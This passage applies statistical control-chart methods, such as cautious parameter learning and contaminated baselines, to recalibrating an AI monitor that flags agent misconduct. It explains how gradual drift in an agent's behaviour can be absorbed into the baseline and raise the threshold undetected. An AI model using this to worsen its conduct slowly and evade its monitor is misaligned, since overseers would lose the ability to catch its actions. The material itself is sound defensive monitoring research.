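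With clean data, charts that started from five groups eventually performed about as well as charts set up from 2,000 groups at once. With contaminated data, the outcome depended on how quickly each chart detected the shift, because flagged groups were left out of the estimates. The Shewhart chart flagged 99.99% of the groups with large shifts but only about 1% of those with small shifts. The EWMA chart flagged 70% of the groups with large shifts and included the rest in its estimates. Huberts and colleagues recommend updating whenever the operator can find the cause of an alarm and when it began.

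In these two-sided charts, contamination caused more false alarms because the centre line moved away from the true mean and ordinary groups fell outside the limits. A monitor with only an upper threshold would instead raise fewer false alarms and miss more misconduct.

Leaving out groups that had raised false alarms made no difference in the simulations. For a percentile threshold it would be a serious mistake, because it amounts to trimming. Suppose the company sets a new 1% threshold each week on the past week's unflagged actions. The first threshold flags 1% of benign actions, the next flags 1% of the remaining 99% as well, and so on. After k updates the false alarm rate is

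1 − 0.99ᵏ⁺¹,

or 10.5% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. The maintenance monitor that judged new estimates only against those it had accepted fell into a similar trap. The company can avoid it by returning confirmed false alarms to the baseline, since reviewers read the flagged actions anyway.

### Cautious learning

Capizzi and Masarotto proposed a compromise in 2019, called cautious learning. The chart waits until the recent data look ordinary before it adds them to the estimates. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, give the rule. Let d be the number of observations since the last update, and let x̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation estimated at that update. The chart updates when

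Σ ((xⱼ − x̄)/s)² < A·d − B, summed over the last d observations.

Capizzi and Masarotto suggest A = 1.5 and B = 50. If the estimates are accurate and the process is in control, each term on the left averages 1. The right side gains about 0.5 per observation on the left and needs roughly 100 observations to make up the 50. After a shift of δ standard deviations, each term averages 1 + δ², so the expected wait is about

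B / (A − 1 − δ²).

A shift of 0.5 lengthens the wait to 200 observations. For shifts above 0.71, the left side grows faster than the right, so the chart will usually not update at all.

The limits also follow the exceedance criterion. They start wide and narrow as the estimates improve. *Supplementary Material to “Guaranteed In-Control Control Chart Performance with Cautious Parameter Learning”* tabulates the constants. For a target ARL of 500, they include:

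| Chart | Limit with a known baseline | Added at the start with 50 baseline cases | Added with 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | 3.09 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | 2.96 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | 5.07 | 2.91 | 0.44 |

Capizzi and Masarotto report that cautious learning reduces variation in the in-control average run length and detects real changes significantly faster than fixed limits with the same kind of guarantee.

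When a shift is small, the rule often still adds shifted data to the baseline. In simulations by Huberts and colleagues, with 50 baseline observations and a shift of half a standard deviation, more than 60% of Shewhart charts updated before they raised an alarm. Surprisingly, updating on shifted data could improve detection. With 50 observations, a fixed Shewhart chart needs limits at 3.61 estimated standard deviations to meet the guarantee. After another 115 observations it needs only 3.26, and if those 115 contain a shift of 0.25, the narrower limits help detection more than the small error in the mean harms it. With 500 baseline observations, there is much less to gain from updating, and it often made detection worse. Huberts and colleagues advise operators with that much data to consider not updating at all.

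They also fitted simple formulas for A and B to their simulations and tried them on torque measurements from truck engines, where a shift appeared shortly after the 200th bolt. The chart never updated with A = 1.5 and B = 50, and it raised an alarm at the 255th bolt. With A = 2 and B = 30.4, it updated several times and raised an alarm about 35 bolts sooner. One series of bolts is weak evidence for the formulas, and the paper warns that they may not work for other chart settings.

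Zago and Capizzi (2022), in *Profile monitoring based on adaptive parameter learning*, use a simpler rule. Their EWMA detects only increases and can't fall below zero. They update the estimates only when the EWMA is exactly zero, meaning there is no current evidence of a rise. They tested the rule on simulated counts with an average of 4 and a baseline of 50, and required a 90% chance of an ARL above 500. For a small shift, the rule performed better overall than either fixed estimates or constant updating. It beat fixed estimates even when the shift came at the start, because its limit was lower. In a second test, on fitted curves, constant updating did better when the shift came late. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Alternative parameter learning schemes for monitoring process stability*, found much the same with a more general rule, which they illustrate with the sudden rise in intensive-care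 patients in New York in 2020.

Later work extends cautious learning to charts that monitor the mean and variance together. Wendler, Beruvides and Tercero Gómez (2025), in *Calibration of a joint monitoring scheme with cautious parameter learning*, explain that the difficulty is finding individual limits that together meet the guarantee. *Cautious parameter learning for a joint mean and variance monitoring CUSUM scheme* (2025) compares updating rules across a range of possible change times and favours a conservative rule even when the baseline is small. Huberts and colleagues favoured faster updating with small baselines, but they studied shifts present from the first monitored observation, so the chart had no clean data after the baseline with which to update its estimates.

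### Recalibrating an AI monitor

These studies concern averages and variances, mostly of normally distributed data. An AI monitor's percentile threshold needs different procedures, and the four below are untested proposals drawn from the statistics.

The first approach is to recalibrate after every update to the model or the monitor and, between updates, whenever a chart signals drift or a fixed period ends. If an update changes how the monitor scores the same text, the company should drop the old scores from the baseline. Before release, it can run its stored benign transcripts through the new version to get a provisional threshold. Once the new version is live, the company draws 1,000 random actions, or tasks if it counts alarms by task, and reviewers read them from the highest score down until they reach the fifth harmless one. An experiment by Tehabsim and colleagues partly supports recalibration,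 which restored one detector's false alarm rate but lowered detection. Recalibrating very often has a drawback, because each new threshold has its own chance of pushing the false alarm rate over the limit.

People should also label a sample of unflagged traffic, because misconduct that the monitor misses contaminates the next baseline. A random sample finds very little of it. If ten bad actions a day pass among 99,000 unflagged ones, reading 200 a day at random finds one about every 50 days. In the running example with normally distributed scores, nearly half of the missed bad actions lie in the 2% of traffic just below the threshold. Reading 200 of those 2,000 actions a day finds one about every two days. The company still needs some random labels, because sampling near the threshold misses bad actions with low scores. *Stream-Based Active Learning for Process Monitoring* (Capezza, Lepore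 and Paynabar, 2026) studies a related problem in industry, where labels reveal the true state of the process.

A frozen reference set is a collection of cases that the company scores alongside live traffic and never updates. It should contain both known misconduct and benign work. Before adopting a new threshold, the company counts how many of the stored bad actions it would catch. If the old threshold catches 150 of 200 and the new one catches 120, the drop can't come from a different draw of test cases, because both were tested on the same set. The set will become less representative of live traffic over time, and it can't show whether the monitor catches kinds of misconduct that the set doesn't contain. The company can put new cases in a separate set to keep the old comparison intact.

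The last proposal is to limit how far the threshold may move without a person's approval. Increases need a stricter limit than decreases, because a threshold that is too high is harder to notice than one that is too low.

### Why slow change is hardest

Suppose the average score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week. A 1% threshold set from 1,000 normal scores has a sampling error of about 0.12, six times as large, so no single weekly update looks unusual. After a year the scores have risen by 1.04. How visible this is depends on the baseline:

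| Baseline | Gap between the current average and the baseline average after a year |
|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 1.04 |
| All data so far | 0.52 |
| The last four weeks | 0.04 |

With a four-week baseline, the gap between current scores and the baseline stays at 0.04 however long the rise continues, so a chart that compares the two will practically never detect the rise.

If the scores rose for a harmless reason, perhaps because customers bring harder tasks, a frozen threshold produces false alarms on 10% of benign actions by the end of the year. Updating the threshold to follow the scores keeps that rate at 1%, but raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.37. The chance of detecting bad actions whose scores haven't changed then falls from 75% to 36%. If the scores rose because the agent was behaving slightly worse each week, the updates have made that worse behavior part of the baseline.

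The company should therefore limit how far the threshold can move from the last one that a person approved. Suppose it requires a review after a rise of 0.3. If the rise is measured from the approved threshold, the drift alone reaches this limit in 15 weeks, when the detection rate for unchanged bad actions has fallen to 65%. The limit is almost useless if the rise is measured from the previous week's threshold, because sampling error alone would exceed it in about 4% of weeks and the drift raises that only to 5%.

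The review can't rely on the scores, because harder tasks and worse behaviour can both raise them. Reviewers have to compare recent actions that score between the old and new thresholds with actions from the approved baseline period, and judge whether the recent ones are still acceptable. Preferably, they do this without knowing which actions are recent.
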